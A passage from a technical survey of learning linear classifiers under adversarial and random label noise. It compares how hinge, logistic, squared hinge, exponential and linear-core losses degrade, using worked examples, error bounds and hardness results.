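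Their clean data has just two points in the plane, both with the label +1:

- A share 2ε of the examples lies at (M/√(1 − M²), 0), very close to the origin.
- The rest lies at (0, 1).

The classifier with weights (√(1 − M²), M) gives both points a score of M. Whenever the adversary can supply an example, it picks (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability and labels it −1.

The examples at (1, 0) do the damage. Let p be the share of the sample at the clean point near the origin, and q the share at (1, 0). Only these examples involve the first weight v₁, and at v₁ = 0 the slope of the average loss in v₁ is

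|φ′(0)| × (q − pM/√(1 − M²)).

If q is larger than pM/√(1 − M²), the slope is positive whatever the second weight is. The minimiser then has a negative v₁ and misclassifies the clean point near the origin, so its error on clean data is at least 2ε, twice the target. The false labels at (0, 1) ensure that a minimum exists, because the loss grows in every direction when both labels are present at that point.

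Suppose M = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, so that η = 16εM = 0.8%. In a sample of 10,000, about 992 examples lie near the origin and pull v₁ up with a total force of 992 × 0.01 = 9.9. About 40 lie at (1, 0) and pull it down with a force of 40. The minimiser gets 10% of the clean data wrong. On average, any η above roughly 4εM would reverse v₁. The factor of 16 leaves room for chance variation in the sample and keeps the learner's probability of success to at most e^(−c/M) for some constant c > 0. For samples of at most 1/(32εM²) examples, Long and Servedio use a different distribution, on which every learner fails even without noise.

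A penalty on large weights (a regulariser) doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't on the four points. Long and Servedio allow any penalty that sums a convex, differentiable function of each weight, provided the function is never negative and is zero at zero. Its slope at zero is therefore also zero. A penalty on absolute values isn't differentiable at zero and may keep v₁ at exactly zero, but the clean point near the origin then has a score of zero, which still counts as a mistake.

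Long and Servedio's earlier 2008 paper also concerns convex losses, but it fixes the noise rate first and then chooses a margin so small that minimising the loss gives a bad classifier. Here the margin is fixed first, and the question is how much noise a learner can tolerate at that margin.

### Boosting random votes

Older methods already tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order εM. One is the Perceptron, which goes through the examples one at a time and adds yx to its weights after each mistake. No learner can tolerate a rate above ε/(1 + ε), which is larger by a factor of about 1/M. Long and Servedio's boosting algorithm closes a small part of this gap by tolerating a rate of order εM√log(1/M).

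The algorithm starts from random linear classifiers through the origin, each of which is right about half the time. If a classifier's weight vector makes an acute angle with the true one, its chance of getting any given example wrong is at most 1/2 − M/π. Long and Servedio take a majority vote of k of these random classifiers. If all k angles are acute, the vote's advantage over guessing is of order M√k. This happens with probability 2^(−k), so a large k would require too many attempts. With k of about log(1/M), the probability is still of order M to a constant power, so a polynomial number of attempts is enough.

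The algorithm generates many of these votes, keeps the one with the fewest errors on the current weighted sample, reweights the examples and repeats. The votes don't depend on the data, so the adversary can only influence which of them the algorithm selects. To limit that influence, the algorithm uses a form of boosting that never raises an example's weight by more than a factor of order 1/ε. The corrupted examples then have a total weight of at most order η/ε. Each round makes progress as long as this total is less than the vote's advantage.

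The gain over older methods is modest, because √log(1/M) is about 2.1 at M = 0.01 and the constants in the proof are poor. The algorithm also returns a weighted vote of many small votes rather than a single linear classifier. Long and Servedio left open whether a single linear classifier could do as well.

### The hinge loss on richer features

The lower bounds for convex losses apply to scores that are linear in the original features. *Learning Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) avoids these bounds by minimising the hinge loss with a kernel, which lets the score include products of features. Its guarantee has the same form as the (B + 1)ν bound, but with a smaller range of scores in place of B.

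Let z be the distance of a point from the best boundary, with a minus sign on the negative side, and let the score be a polynomial p(z) that satisfies p(−z) = −p(z). If p(z) is at least 1 for every z from M to 1 and its size never exceeds α, the three inequalities give an error of at most (1 + α)ν. The linear choice p(z) = z/M has α = B. A cubic does better:

p(z) = (1/M + M/(1 + M))z − z³/(M(1 + M)).

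This score equals 1 at z = M and again at z = 1, and peaks in between at about 0.385B. A false label at the far edge of the ball has a loss of B + 1 under the linear score but only 2 under this one. The false labels with the largest loss are now a little over halfway out. With B = 100 and ν = 0.001, the guarantee falls from 10.1% to about 4.1%. For linear scores, the three groups force an error of about 5% with any convex loss.

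Better polynomials give the same √log(1/M) gain as the boosting algorithm, so a convex loss can achieve it too. For larger gains, the running time increases quickly.

Daniely and colleagues then showed that no kernel method can do much better. For any convex loss that never falls below the zero-one loss, and any kernel method that uses a number of examples polynomial in B, there is a data set on which the method's error is at least of order B/polylog(B) times the best margin error, where polylog(B) is a power of log B. The bound applies only for large B, so it doesn't rule out constant-factor gains like the cubic's.

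Their proof resembles the three-group example. Most of the data lies at distance M from the boundary, with 70% of it on the positive side and 30% on the negative side. The remaining share λ is spread between −1/8 and 1/8 and has random labels. Because the labels are random, large scores of either sign incur a large loss there, so the minimiser has to keep its scores moderate. Daniely and colleagues show that in high dimensions, the average score of any efficient kernel method over all points at the same distance from the boundary behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Such a polynomial can't rise steeply if its values near the boundary are moderate, so it has almost the same value at −M and at M. The classifier therefore gives both sides the majority's label, and its error is close to 30%, although the best linear classifier's is only about λ/2.

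This also shows that the convergence in Steinwart's consistency result can be slow. A support vector machine with a universal kernel approaches the lowest possible error, but in the worst case it needs a number of examples exponential in a power of B to bring its error within twice the best margin error.

### Counting mistakes directly

Some algorithms achieve a much smaller factor, or none at all, by taking more than polynomial time. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010) gives an algorithm that matches the best margin classifier up to a small additive error, in time exponential in B. The algorithm uses a kernel, so it doesn't return a linear classifier.

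*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) gives algorithms that return a linear classifier. The one for small approximation factors starts with zero weights and finds the current classifier's margin mistakes, which are the examples it gets wrong or gets right too narrowly. If it makes many more of these than the best classifier does, the correction its weights need must point partly along the few directions in which these examples vary most. The algorithm tries a fine grid of corrections in those directions and repeats the process for each. It then keeps the candidate with the fewest margin mistakes, counting a false label far from the boundary as one mistake, the same as any other.

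The table compares these guarantees. Each holds up to a small additive error ε, and the symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors.

| Method | Output | Error at most | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, original features | Linear classifier | (B + 1)ν | Polynomial |
| Hinge loss, cubic kernel | Cubic score | (0.385B + 2.2)ν | Polynomial |
| Boosting (Long and Servedio) | Vote of linear classifiers | Order Bν/√log B | Polynomial |
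| Search, any factor α (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | Linear classifier | αν | poly(d) × (1/ε)^Õ((B/α)²) |
| Search, factor near 1 (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | Linear classifier | 1.01ν | poly(d/ε) × 2^Õ(B²) |
| Kernel method (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) | Kernel score | ν | (B/ε)^O(B) |

If α is a fixed fraction of B, such as B/10, the search for a linear classifier takes polynomial time. So the lower bound of about νB/2 applies to convex losses, and other polynomial-time methods can beat it and still return a linear classifier. This has little practical use, because the exponent for B/10 is already around 100. A factor near 1 is just as impractical, because even at M = 0.1, B² is 100, and 2^100 is about 10^30.

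### Limits on any efficient algorithm

Some of this running time is probably unavoidable. Ben-David and Simon showed that learning with a margin is hard, and Diakonikolas and colleagues extend that result to approximate answers. They assume a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that logical satisfiability problems take exponential time. Under this assumption, any algorithm that returns a linear classifier with an error within a constant factor of the best margin error needs time of about 2^(B^(2 − o(1))), so their algorithm is close to optimal. Under other conjectures, polynomial time isn't enough even to get within a factor of B^c, for some small positive constant c.

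Learners that can return any rule at all face weaker limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that these learners can't match the best margin classifier in time polynomial in B, assuming that a lattice problem from cryptography is hard. The problem is to find the shortest non-zero vector in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Their proof considers data where an example is positive only when k linear classifiers all label it positive. Some linear classifier always does slightly better than guessing on such data. A learner that matched it would also beat guessing, and boosting could turn that small advantage into an accurate rule. Learning these rules efficiently would also solve the lattice problem efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard.

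Daniely and colleagues also cite a 2013 result that, under a different complexity assumption, rules out every constant factor for polynomial-time learners that can return any rule. The best known of these learners have a factor of order B/√log B, so a wide gap remains. In 2025, Shen still listed Long and Servedio's noise rate as the best for efficient algorithms that assume only a margin. Higher rates are possible when the features are also spread out.

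Methods that don't minimise a convex loss also need a margin. Tiegel (2022) proved in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* that, without one, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. This holds whatever kind of rule the algorithm returns, even if the best linear classifier's error shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

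The factor of B also depends on the adversary's freedom to choose which examples to corrupt. Under Massart noise at rate η, corruption is random instead. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) reports that polynomial-time algorithms then reach an error of η + ε on data with a margin, with no factor of B. With η = 1%, the error is about 1% at any margin, though a smaller margin requires more examples. The paper also cites strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can get below η, even when the best classifier's error is much lower.

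## How the shape of the loss changes the damage

No convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's worst case by more than a factor of 2, but several common losses do much worse. The damage depends partly on how fast the loss grows for badly misclassified points, because this determines how much each false label adds to the total loss. It also depends on whether the loss reaches zero at a finite signed score. If it doesn't, every correctly labelled example adds to the total too.

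Both features appear in a general version of the hinge bound. Let φ be a convex loss that never increases and never falls below zero, and let h be a linear classifier that minimises its average. As before, g meets the margin condition on all but a share ν of the examples, and its scores lie in [−B, B]. The hinge argument carries over: every mistake of h costs at least φ(0), while under g a corrupted example costs at most φ(−B) and any other example at most φ(1), so

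error of h ≤ [νφ(−B) + (1 − ν)φ(1)]/φ(0).

For the hinge loss, this again gives (B + 1)ν. The squared hinge loss is also zero at a signed score of 1, but it equals (B + 1)² for a false label at the far edge of the ball, so its bound is ν(B + 1)². At M = 0.1, that bound exceeds 100% when only 1% of the labels are corrupted.

### Losses that never reach zero

For the logistic loss, φ(1)/φ(0) is 0.45, so the bound stays near 45% however small ν is. We can do better by changing the length of g's weights. Multiplying them by k > 0 leaves its decisions alone, and h still has the lower average loss, so

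error of h ≤ [νφ(−kB) + (1 − ν)φ(k)]/φ(0).

A larger k lowers the loss on the correctly labelled examples and raises it on the mislabelled ones. For the logistic loss, φ(−kB) is close to kB, and φ(k) is less than e^(−k). With k = ln(1/(νB)), the numerator is about νB ln(1/(νB)) + νB. The bound is then of order νB log(1/(νB)), a logarithmic factor worse than the hinge bound.

The exponential loss gains much less from rescaling, because the false labels cost νe^(kB) while the other examples save only through e^(−k). The best k gives a bound of about

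(1 + 1/B)(νB)^(1/(B + 1)).

This bound is useless unless ν is exponentially small in B. At B = 10, ν must be about 0.00002 for a bound of 50%, and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a bound of 10%.

Rescaling also helps the squared hinge loss a little. With the best k, its bound is ν(1 − ν)(B + 1)²/(1 − ν + νB²). The next table gives the best bound from this argument for each loss, with νB = 0.01 in all three columns.

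| Loss | B = 10, ν = 0.001 | B = 100, ν = 0.0001 | B = 1,000, ν = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Logistic | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Squared hinge | 11% | 51% | 91% |
| Exponential | 72% | 96% | 99.6% |

The hinge and logistic bounds depend almost entirely on νB. The other two bounds get worse as the margin shrinks, even though the share of corrupted labels shrinks in proportion.

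These are only upper bounds, so they can't prove that one loss is worse than another. To prove that, we need data on which a loss fails.

### One data set, four losses

We can reuse the three groups from the proof of the general lower bound, again with ν = 0.01 and M = 0.1, but with the correctly labelled minority enlarged to β = 0.2. Out of 1,000 examples, 10 lie at −1 with the false label +1, 200 lie at −0.1 with the label −1, and 790 lie at 0.1 with the label +1. The classifier with score 10x makes 10 mistakes.

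This classifier also minimises the hinge loss. The pull of an example is the rate at which its loss falls as its signed score rises. Under the hinge loss, a false example at −1 pulls with force 1. The other examples have a signed score of exactly 1, at the corner of the loss, where the pull can be anything from 0 to 1. Let the minority pull with a total force of 55 and the majority with 45. The forces on b then balance, because 10 + 45 = 55, and so do the forces on w, because 10 × 1 = 0.1 × (55 + 45). The hinge minimiser's error is therefore 1%.

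For the squared hinge loss, suppose first that every signed score at the minimum is below 1. The loss of each example is then (1 − z)² = (y − s)², where s is its score, so the minimiser is the ordinary least-squares line through the labels. It needs four averages:

- mean of x: −0.01 − 0.02 + 0.079 = 0.049
- mean of y: 0.01 − 0.2 + 0.79 = 0.6
- mean of x²: 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.0079 = 0.0199
- mean of xy: −0.01 + 0.02 + 0.079 = 0.089

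The slope is

w = (0.089 − 0.049 × 0.6)/(0.0199 − 0.049²) = 0.0596/0.0175 ≈ 3.41,

and the offset is b = 0.6 − 3.41 × 0.049 ≈ 0.43. The scores at −1, −0.1 and 0.1 are −2.97, 0.09 and 0.77, so the signed scores are indeed all below 1. The minority has a positive score and a negative label. This classifier therefore gets all 200 of those examples wrong, as well as the 10 false ones, for an error of 21%.

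Its average squared hinge loss is 0.437. The classifier with score 10x has an average loss of 1.21, all of it from ten examples with a loss of 121 each. Every line that labels the minority correctly has an average loss of at least 0.441.

The same calculation for the other two losses gives the rest of this table. The last column shows the size at which the minimiser starts to label the minority correctly, with ν and M unchanged.

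| Loss | w | b | Score at −0.1 | Error | Largest minority misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1% | 5.5% |
| Logistic | 18.9 | 0.92 | −0.97 | 1% | 11% |
| Squared hinge | 3.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 21% | 24% |
| Exponential | 2.60 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 21% | 43% |

The last column follows from the balance equation for the three groups, β = (a/c) × ν(B + 1)/2, where a is the pull at −1 and c the pull at −M. When the minimiser is about to switch, the minority has a score of zero, so a/c is the pull of a far false label divided by the pull of a point on the boundary. For the hinge loss both pulls are 1, so the ratio is 1. For the logistic loss the pull is 1/2 on the boundary and almost 1 far on the wrong side, so the ratio is almost 2. For the squared hinge loss the ratio grows with the false label's distance from the boundary, and for the exponential loss it grows exponentially.

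For the squared hinge loss, this also shows that the damage can grow quadratically with B. When νB² is small, the majority has a signed score close to 1 at the switch, so w is about B/2 and a/c is about (B + 1)/2. The minimiser can then misclassify a minority of about ν(B + 1)²/4, which is within a factor of 4 of the upper bound.

At ν = 0.01 and B = 10, the hinge loss never gives an error above 11% if the margin classifier's scores stay within [−B, B]. The logistic loss can give 12%, and on the three groups the squared hinge loss can give about 25% and the exponential loss 44%.

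### Lower bounds for each loss

Ben-David and colleagues prove lower bounds that hold for whole families of losses. For any non-negative convex loss and any t between 0 and 1, they show that the error guarantee is at least

ν[φ(−(B − 5)t/2) − φ(2t)] / (2[φ(−2t) − φ(2t)]),

or 1/8 if that is smaller. The numerator again contains the loss of a far false label, and the denominator measures how much the loss changes near the boundary. Setting t = 1/2 gives the middle three rows of the table.

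| Loss | The error guarantee is at least | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss | ν(B + 1)/2 | 1/2 |
| Logistic | ν(ln(1 + e^((B − 5)/4)) − 0.32)/2 | 1/8 |
| Squared hinge | ν(B − 1)²/128 | 1/8 |
| Exponential | ν(e^((B − 1)/4) − 1)/(2(e² − 1)) | 1/8 |
| λ-strongly convex, with slopes of at most L between −1 and 1 | λν(B − 1)²/(64L) | 1/16 |

The exponential row of the table has e^((B − 1)/4) where the published version has e^B, which doesn't follow from the formula. At t = 1/2 the numerator is e^((B − 5)/4) − e^(−1) and the denominator is 2(e − e^(−1)), and multiplying both by e gives the row above. Even t = 1, the largest value allowed, gives an exponent of only (B − 1)/2 after the same multiplication. The qualitative conclusion still holds because the bound grows exponentially in B.

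The published rate may still be closer to the truth than the derived one. At B = 10 and ν = 0.0001, the derived bound is below ν and so is uninformative, yet the exponential minimiser on the three groups misclassifies a minority of up to about 24%.

The other specific bounds are also weak at moderate margins. For the squared hinge loss, ν(B − 1)²/128 exceeds the bound for all convex losses only when B is above about 67. For the logistic loss, the specific bound grows like νB/8 and never exceeds the general one. These specific bounds establish how the damage grows as the margin shrinks, but the three-group calculation gives better numbers.

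A loss φ is λ-strongly convex if φ(z) − λz²/2 is convex, which means that φ curves upwards at least as much as the parabola λz²/2 everywhere. The standard example is the squared loss (1 − z)², with λ = 2. Its steepest slope between −1 and 1 has size 4, so the last row gives ν(B − 1)²/128, the same as for the squared hinge loss. The condition applies to the loss as a function of the signed score, so the hinge loss doesn't become strongly convex when a penalty on large weights makes the training objective strongly convex in the weights.

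A strongly convex loss grows at least quadratically on the left and rises again on the right, and the rise on the right can cause mistakes by itself. Take 100 examples at −0.1 with the label −1, 450 at 0.1 with the label +1, and 450 at 1 with the label +1. No labels are false, and a boundary at zero classifies every example correctly. The least-squares line has w = 0.53 and b = 0.54, so it labels all the examples positive and gets 10% wrong. The squared loss penalises a steeper line for giving the correctly labelled points at 1 a score above 1. This example contradicts Ben-David and colleagues' statement that minimising any convex loss with a negative slope at zero gives no errors when some linear classifier fits all the labels. The squared hinge loss avoids the problem because it stays at zero beyond 1.

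### How fast excess loss becomes excess error

The hinge loss has a second advantage over smooth losses, which comes from a different theory and is easily confused with the first. It concerns the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, which uses a classifier's excess loss to limit how far its error can exceed the lowest error any function can achieve.

At a single point where 55% of the labels are +1, a classifier that gives a score just below zero predicts the minority label, so its error is 55% instead of 45%, an excess of 0.1. Its excess hinge loss is also 0.1, but its excess squared hinge loss is 0.01, and its excess logistic and exponential losses are both about 0.005. If 50.5% of the labels are +1, the excess error and excess hinge loss fall to 0.01, while the excess squared hinge loss falls to 0.0001. For the smooth losses, an excess error ten times smaller requires an excess loss a hundred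 times smaller.

Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, prove that this split is general. For every consistent convex loss made of finitely many straight pieces, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss. If the loss has a smoothly changing gradient and the expected loss is strongly convex near the decision boundary, the excess error can be as large as a constant times the square root of the excess loss. Their proof of the second part generalises the example above by keeping the score on the boundary while the labels approach an even split. The excess error then shrinks in proportion to the imbalance, and the excess loss in proportion to the square of the imbalance. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* adds a matching upper bound, so the rate is exactly a square root for twice continuously differentiable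 losses with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero.

This rate depends on the curvature of the loss near a score of zero, whereas the damage from a false label far from the boundary depends on how fast the loss grows at large negative signed scores. A loss can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other. Frongillo and Waggoner give the example of a Huber loss that equals the squared hinge loss down to a signed score of −1 and continues as a straight line below that. It has the slow square-root rate, but it equals only 4B at a signed score of −B, so the general upper bound gives an error of at most 4Bν, the same order as for the hinge loss.

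A fast transfer rate doesn't always help once we count the error from a finite sample. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that the excess loss typically shrinks like 1/√n for piecewise linear losses and can shrink like 1/n for smooth ones. The bound for smooth losses takes the square root of the excess loss, so both give an excess error of order 1/√n.

Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, study the trade-off with a smoothed hinge loss, (1/γ) ln(1 + e^(γ(1 − z))), which approaches the hinge loss as γ grows. A smaller γ makes the loss smoother and easier to minimise, and improves the bound on the sampling error, but weakens the guarantee that a small excess loss means a small excess zero-one error. They are right that the guarantee weakens, but their explicit bound on the excess zero-one error is too optimistic. At γ = 1, for a point with 50.5%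 positive labels and a score just below zero, the excess loss is about 0.00014. Their bound allows an excess error of at most 0.0013, but the actual excess is 0.01.

The ranking also depends on the data. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that smooth convex losses also get a linear rate if no point has nearly balanced labels. For the logistic loss, if the more common label has a probability of at least 70% at every point, the excess error is at most about 12 times the excess loss. Bartlett and colleagues had already found that strictly convex losses can converge faster than the standard theory suggests when few points have nearly balanced labels.

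### Linear-core losses

*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs convex losses that are smooth and have a linear transfer rate, a combination many researchers had once thought impossible. The square-root theorem does not apply to these losses because they have no curvature near the decision boundary. *Linear-Core Surrogates* builds on this idea with explicit formulas that join a straight segment around zero to smooth tails.

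The one-sided version is straight everywhere to the left of 1. Built from the logistic loss, it is

φ(z) = 1 + 2 ln 2 − z for z ≤ 1, and φ(z) = 2 ln(1 + e^(1 − z)) for z > 1.

The two pieces meet at z = 1 with the same height and the same slope of −1. The straight part gives the hinge loss's linear rate, and the tail removes the hinge's corner. In the paper's calculation for a single point with nearly balanced labels, the excess error is proportional to the excess loss, whereas with the logistic loss it is proportional to the square root of the excess loss. If the straight part covers only the scores from −τ to τ, the bound on the excess error becomes the excess loss divided by τ. At τ = 0.00001 the curve is indistinguishable from the logistic loss.

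For corrupted labels, the choice of left tail matters more than the straight core. On the three groups, the one-sided loss switches at the same minority size as the hinge loss, 5.5%, because its slope is constant for signed scores below 1. Its upper bound at B = 10 and ν = 0.001 is 3.2%, between the hinge loss's 1.1% and the logistic loss's 8.1%, because the loss never reaches zero. The two-sided version is straight only between −1 and 1 and then grows like the loss it is built from. With exponential tails, its upper bound at the same values is 77%, slightly worse than that of the exponential loss. Its transfer rate is still linear. Both versions reverse the classifier on the original four points because both are convex with a negative slope at zero.

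*Linear-Core Surrogates* also reports training a neural network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after corrupting between 20% and 60% of the training labels. The corrupted labels are mostly on ambiguous images, such as a dog that looks like a wolf. The losses compared include cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss for many classes, and generalised cross-entropy, which tolerates uniform label noise well. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

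| Corrupted labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, tuned | One-sided linear-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 39.9% |

The gain of one to three percentage points is consistent across noise rates, though the results have no error bars. The paper attributes it to the linear-core loss's constant pull. Late in training with 40% of labels corrupted, cross-entropy pulled the mislabelled images with forces between 0.6 and 1, while the linear-core loss pulled them all with a force of about 1, so it doesn't pull less on false labels. The gain plausibly comes from pulling harder on correctly labelled images near the boundary relative to mislabelled ones, the same ratio that matters for the three groups.

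However, the experiment doesn't test the failure in the three groups. Its false labels lie mostly near the boundary, whereas in the worst case they lie as far from it as possible. A neural network also learns its own features, so its score need not be linear in the original ones.

### Data on which the ranking reverses

The rankings so far come from each loss's worst data set, and it is easy to find other data on which the squared loss does better than the hinge loss. Take 1,000 examples at three positions:

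| Position | Labelled +1 | Labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 80 | 120 |
| 0 | 300 | 200 |
| 1 | 240 | 60 |

The average label is −0.2 at the first position, 0.2 at the second and 0.6 at the third. These averages lie on the line 0.2 + 0.4x, so this line minimises both the squared loss and the squared hinge loss. It predicts the more common label at each position, so it makes 80 + 200 + 60 = 340 mistakes, the fewest any function can make. Minimising the logistic loss gives the same predictions.

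The hinge minimiser gives a score of 1 at all three positions and makes 380 mistakes. Lowering the score at −1 would reduce the loss there, but a straight line can do that only by lowering the score at 0 or raising the score at 1, and either change adds more loss than it removes. At each position, the hinge loss is lowest when the score is 1 or −1, whichever matches the majority label, regardless of the size of the majority. Here those scores are −1, 1 and 1, and no straight line fits all three.

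These results are consistent with the guarantees, because the best linear classifier disagrees with 34% of these labels, and at that level (B + 1)ν is above 68% even for the largest possible margin. The worst-case ranking is informative when a linear classifier with a good margin fits nearly all the labels and the few exceptions may lie far on the wrong side of its boundary. If the labels are uncertain across the whole data set, the best loss depends on how the label probabilities vary with the features. Earlier researchers cited by Ben-David and colleagues had argued something similar.

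Ben-David and colleagues argue that the hinge loss keeps its worst-case advantage over the squared loss after adding the error from a finite sample, but only when there are many features relative to the number of examples. With few features, the squared loss may have a much smaller sampling error, which can outweigh its weaker guarantee when ν is tiny.

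## Random label flips and losses that cancel them

In the four-point example, the adversary placed every false label where it did the most damage. Random label noise instead flips every label with the same probability η < 1/2, so true labels outnumber false ones at every point and that example no longer works. Long and Servedio (2008) proved in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* that random flips can still ruin a linear classifier. For any flip rate between 0 and 1/2 and a wide range of convex losses, they construct data that some linear classifier fits perfectly before the flips. After the flips, the classifier that minimises the loss gets half of the true labels wrong.

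### Three points in the plane

The theorem covers losses that Long and Servedio call convex potentials. These are convex functions of the signed score that never increase, have a continuous derivative and a negative slope at zero, and tend to zero as the score grows. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses qualify. The hinge loss doesn't, because its derivative jumps at 1, but it fails on the same data too.

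Every example has the true label +1, and the classifier has no offset.

| Point | Name | Share | Effect on the minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Large-margin example | 1/4 | Its flipped copies make a large first weight expensive |
| (M, 5M) | Puller | 1/4 | Pulls the second weight up |
| (M, −M) | Penaliser | 1/2 | Pulls the second weight down, but less strongly |

The classifier with score x₁ labels all three points correctly with margin M. But it needs a first weight of 1/M to give the pullers and penalisers a signed score of 1, and the flipped copies of (1, 0) then have a signed score of −1/M. Keeping the first weight small and using the second can give a lower loss. There are half as many pullers as penalisers, but the pullers' second coordinate is five times as large, so the second weight rises. Once the second weight exceeds the first, the penalisers' score M(w₁ − w₂) is negative.

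For the hinge loss we can find the minimiser exactly. The next table takes M = 0.05 and η = 10%.

| | Correct, w = (20, 0) | Minimiser, w = (1, 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at (1, 0) | 20 | 1 |
| Score at (M, 5M) | 1 | 1 |
| Score at (M, −M) | 1 | −0.14 |
| Average hinge loss | 0.675 | 0.656 |
| True labels it gets wrong | 0% | 50% |

Out of 1,000 examples, 25 are copies of (1, 0) with flipped labels. The correct classifier has a loss of 21 on each, so they account for 525 of its total loss of 675.

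For M below 1/6, the hinge minimiser misclassifies the penalisers when M < 5η/(12(1 − 2η)). This threshold is 0.052 at η = 10%. At M = 0.06, the hinge minimiser is (16.7, 0), which makes no mistakes on the true labels. The threshold for the logistic loss is about 0.057.

The general proof relies on the flat tail of a convex potential. At a point with score s, the slope of the expected loss is

(1 − η)φ′(s) − ηφ′(−s).

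As s grows, the first term tends to zero because the loss flattens out, while the second stays at or above η|φ′(0)|. So beyond some score, the rare flipped copies outweigh the common correct ones, however small η is. Long and Servedio look for a minimiser with w₂ = (1 + M)w₁, which puts the penalisers just on the wrong side. They choose the length of the weight vector so that the slope in w₂ is zero, and then vary M. The slope in w₁ is positive for M near zero and negative for large M, so it is zero for some M in between. Since the average loss is convex, that point is a global minimum.

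An offset would solve this problem, since labelling every point +1 is correct. But we can move half of each group to the mirrored point −x and give those points the true label −1. We can then drop the offset by the symmetry argument from the four points, and the rest of the calculation doesn't change.

Long and Servedio's longer 2010 paper of the same title considers two standard precautions for boosting. Stopping training early doesn't help, because they can rotate the data so that boosting reaches the bad minimum in its first round. The other precaution is to cap the sum of the absolute weights before seeing the data. To defeat it, they put slightly more than half of the examples at (2M, −M) and the rest at (−M, 2M), all with the true label +1. For small M the cap keeps every score close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. The minimiser then puts all its weight on the first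 feature and gets the second group wrong. The same calculation works without any flips, so the cap, not the noise, causes this failure.

They also tested boosting on a version with 21 features that are each +1 or −1. A majority vote of the features matches all 4,000 labels before any are flipped. With 10% of labels flipped and 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, which uses the exponential loss, and 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss. MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for misclassified points, still had an error of 27%.

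### Fixing the noise first or the margin first

In their theorem, Long and Servedio choose the margin after the noise rate, unlike in their later bound for malicious noise. The theorem therefore doesn't show that randomly flipping 10% of the labels will ruin a classifier on data with a margin of 0.2. They point out in the 2010 paper that convex potentials might tolerate random noise at rates that depend on the margin.

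The hinge loss tolerates random flips at such rates. If they corrupt a share η of the examples, the classifier that minimises the loss has an error of at most (B + 1)η on the given labels, which is 11% when M = 0.1 and η = 1%.

Random flips can come close to that bound. Using the same three points, we can put 90% of the examples at (1, 0), 3% at the puller and 7% at the penaliser. With M = 0.1 and η = 1%, the hinge minimiser is (1, 1.8), with an average loss of 0.094, compared with 0.101 for the correct classifier (10, 0). The minimiser misclassifies all the penalisers, so its error is 7% on the true labels and 7.9% on the given ones. More generally, the misclassified share of the data can be as large as a constant times η/M, up to a fixed limit. On its worst data, the hinge loss therefore does almost as badly with random flips as with an adversary.

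### When the flip rate varies

Under Massart noise, each point x has its own flip probability η(x), which is at most some η < 1/2. The true classifier is still the best one, because each point's true label remains more likely than the flipped one. Uniform random flips are a special case, so all the failures above can also occur under Massart noise.

Those failures use a few isolated clusters. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the hinge loss can also fail when the points are spread evenly over a disc. The construction uses a second line through the centre, at a small angle to the true boundary. Labels flip with probability η wherever the two lines disagree, and also wherever they agree but the point is closer to the second line than to the true boundary. All other labels are correct. Many flipped examples lie further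 from the true boundary than from the second line, so they add more to the true classifier's hinge loss. For any limit η on the flip probability and any scaling of the hinge loss, some angle makes the minimiser differ from the true classifier. More data doesn't remove the resulting excess error, but the theorem doesn't quantify it, and it may be small.

With a margin, uniform flips are easier to handle than varying ones. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives a convex loss that works for uniform flips if we know the flip rate η. The weights have length at most 1, and an example with score s has a loss of (1 − λ)|s| if the classifier disagrees with its label and −λ|s| if it agrees. If λ = η, a point on the correct side has an expected loss of zero at any distance, because the expected penalty from a flipped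 label cancels the expected reward from an unflipped one. A point on the wrong side has an expected loss of (1 − 2η)|s|. Far points on the correct side no longer affect the expected total, so misclassifying near points to improve the far points' scores doesn't reduce it.

The method also uses a slightly larger λ, which stops the minimiser from setting all the weights to zero, and adds a little Gaussian noise to the points so that mistakes near the boundary incur some loss. The resulting linear classifier has an error of at most η + ε on the noisy labels, and the number of examples the method needs is polynomial in 1/M and 1/ε.

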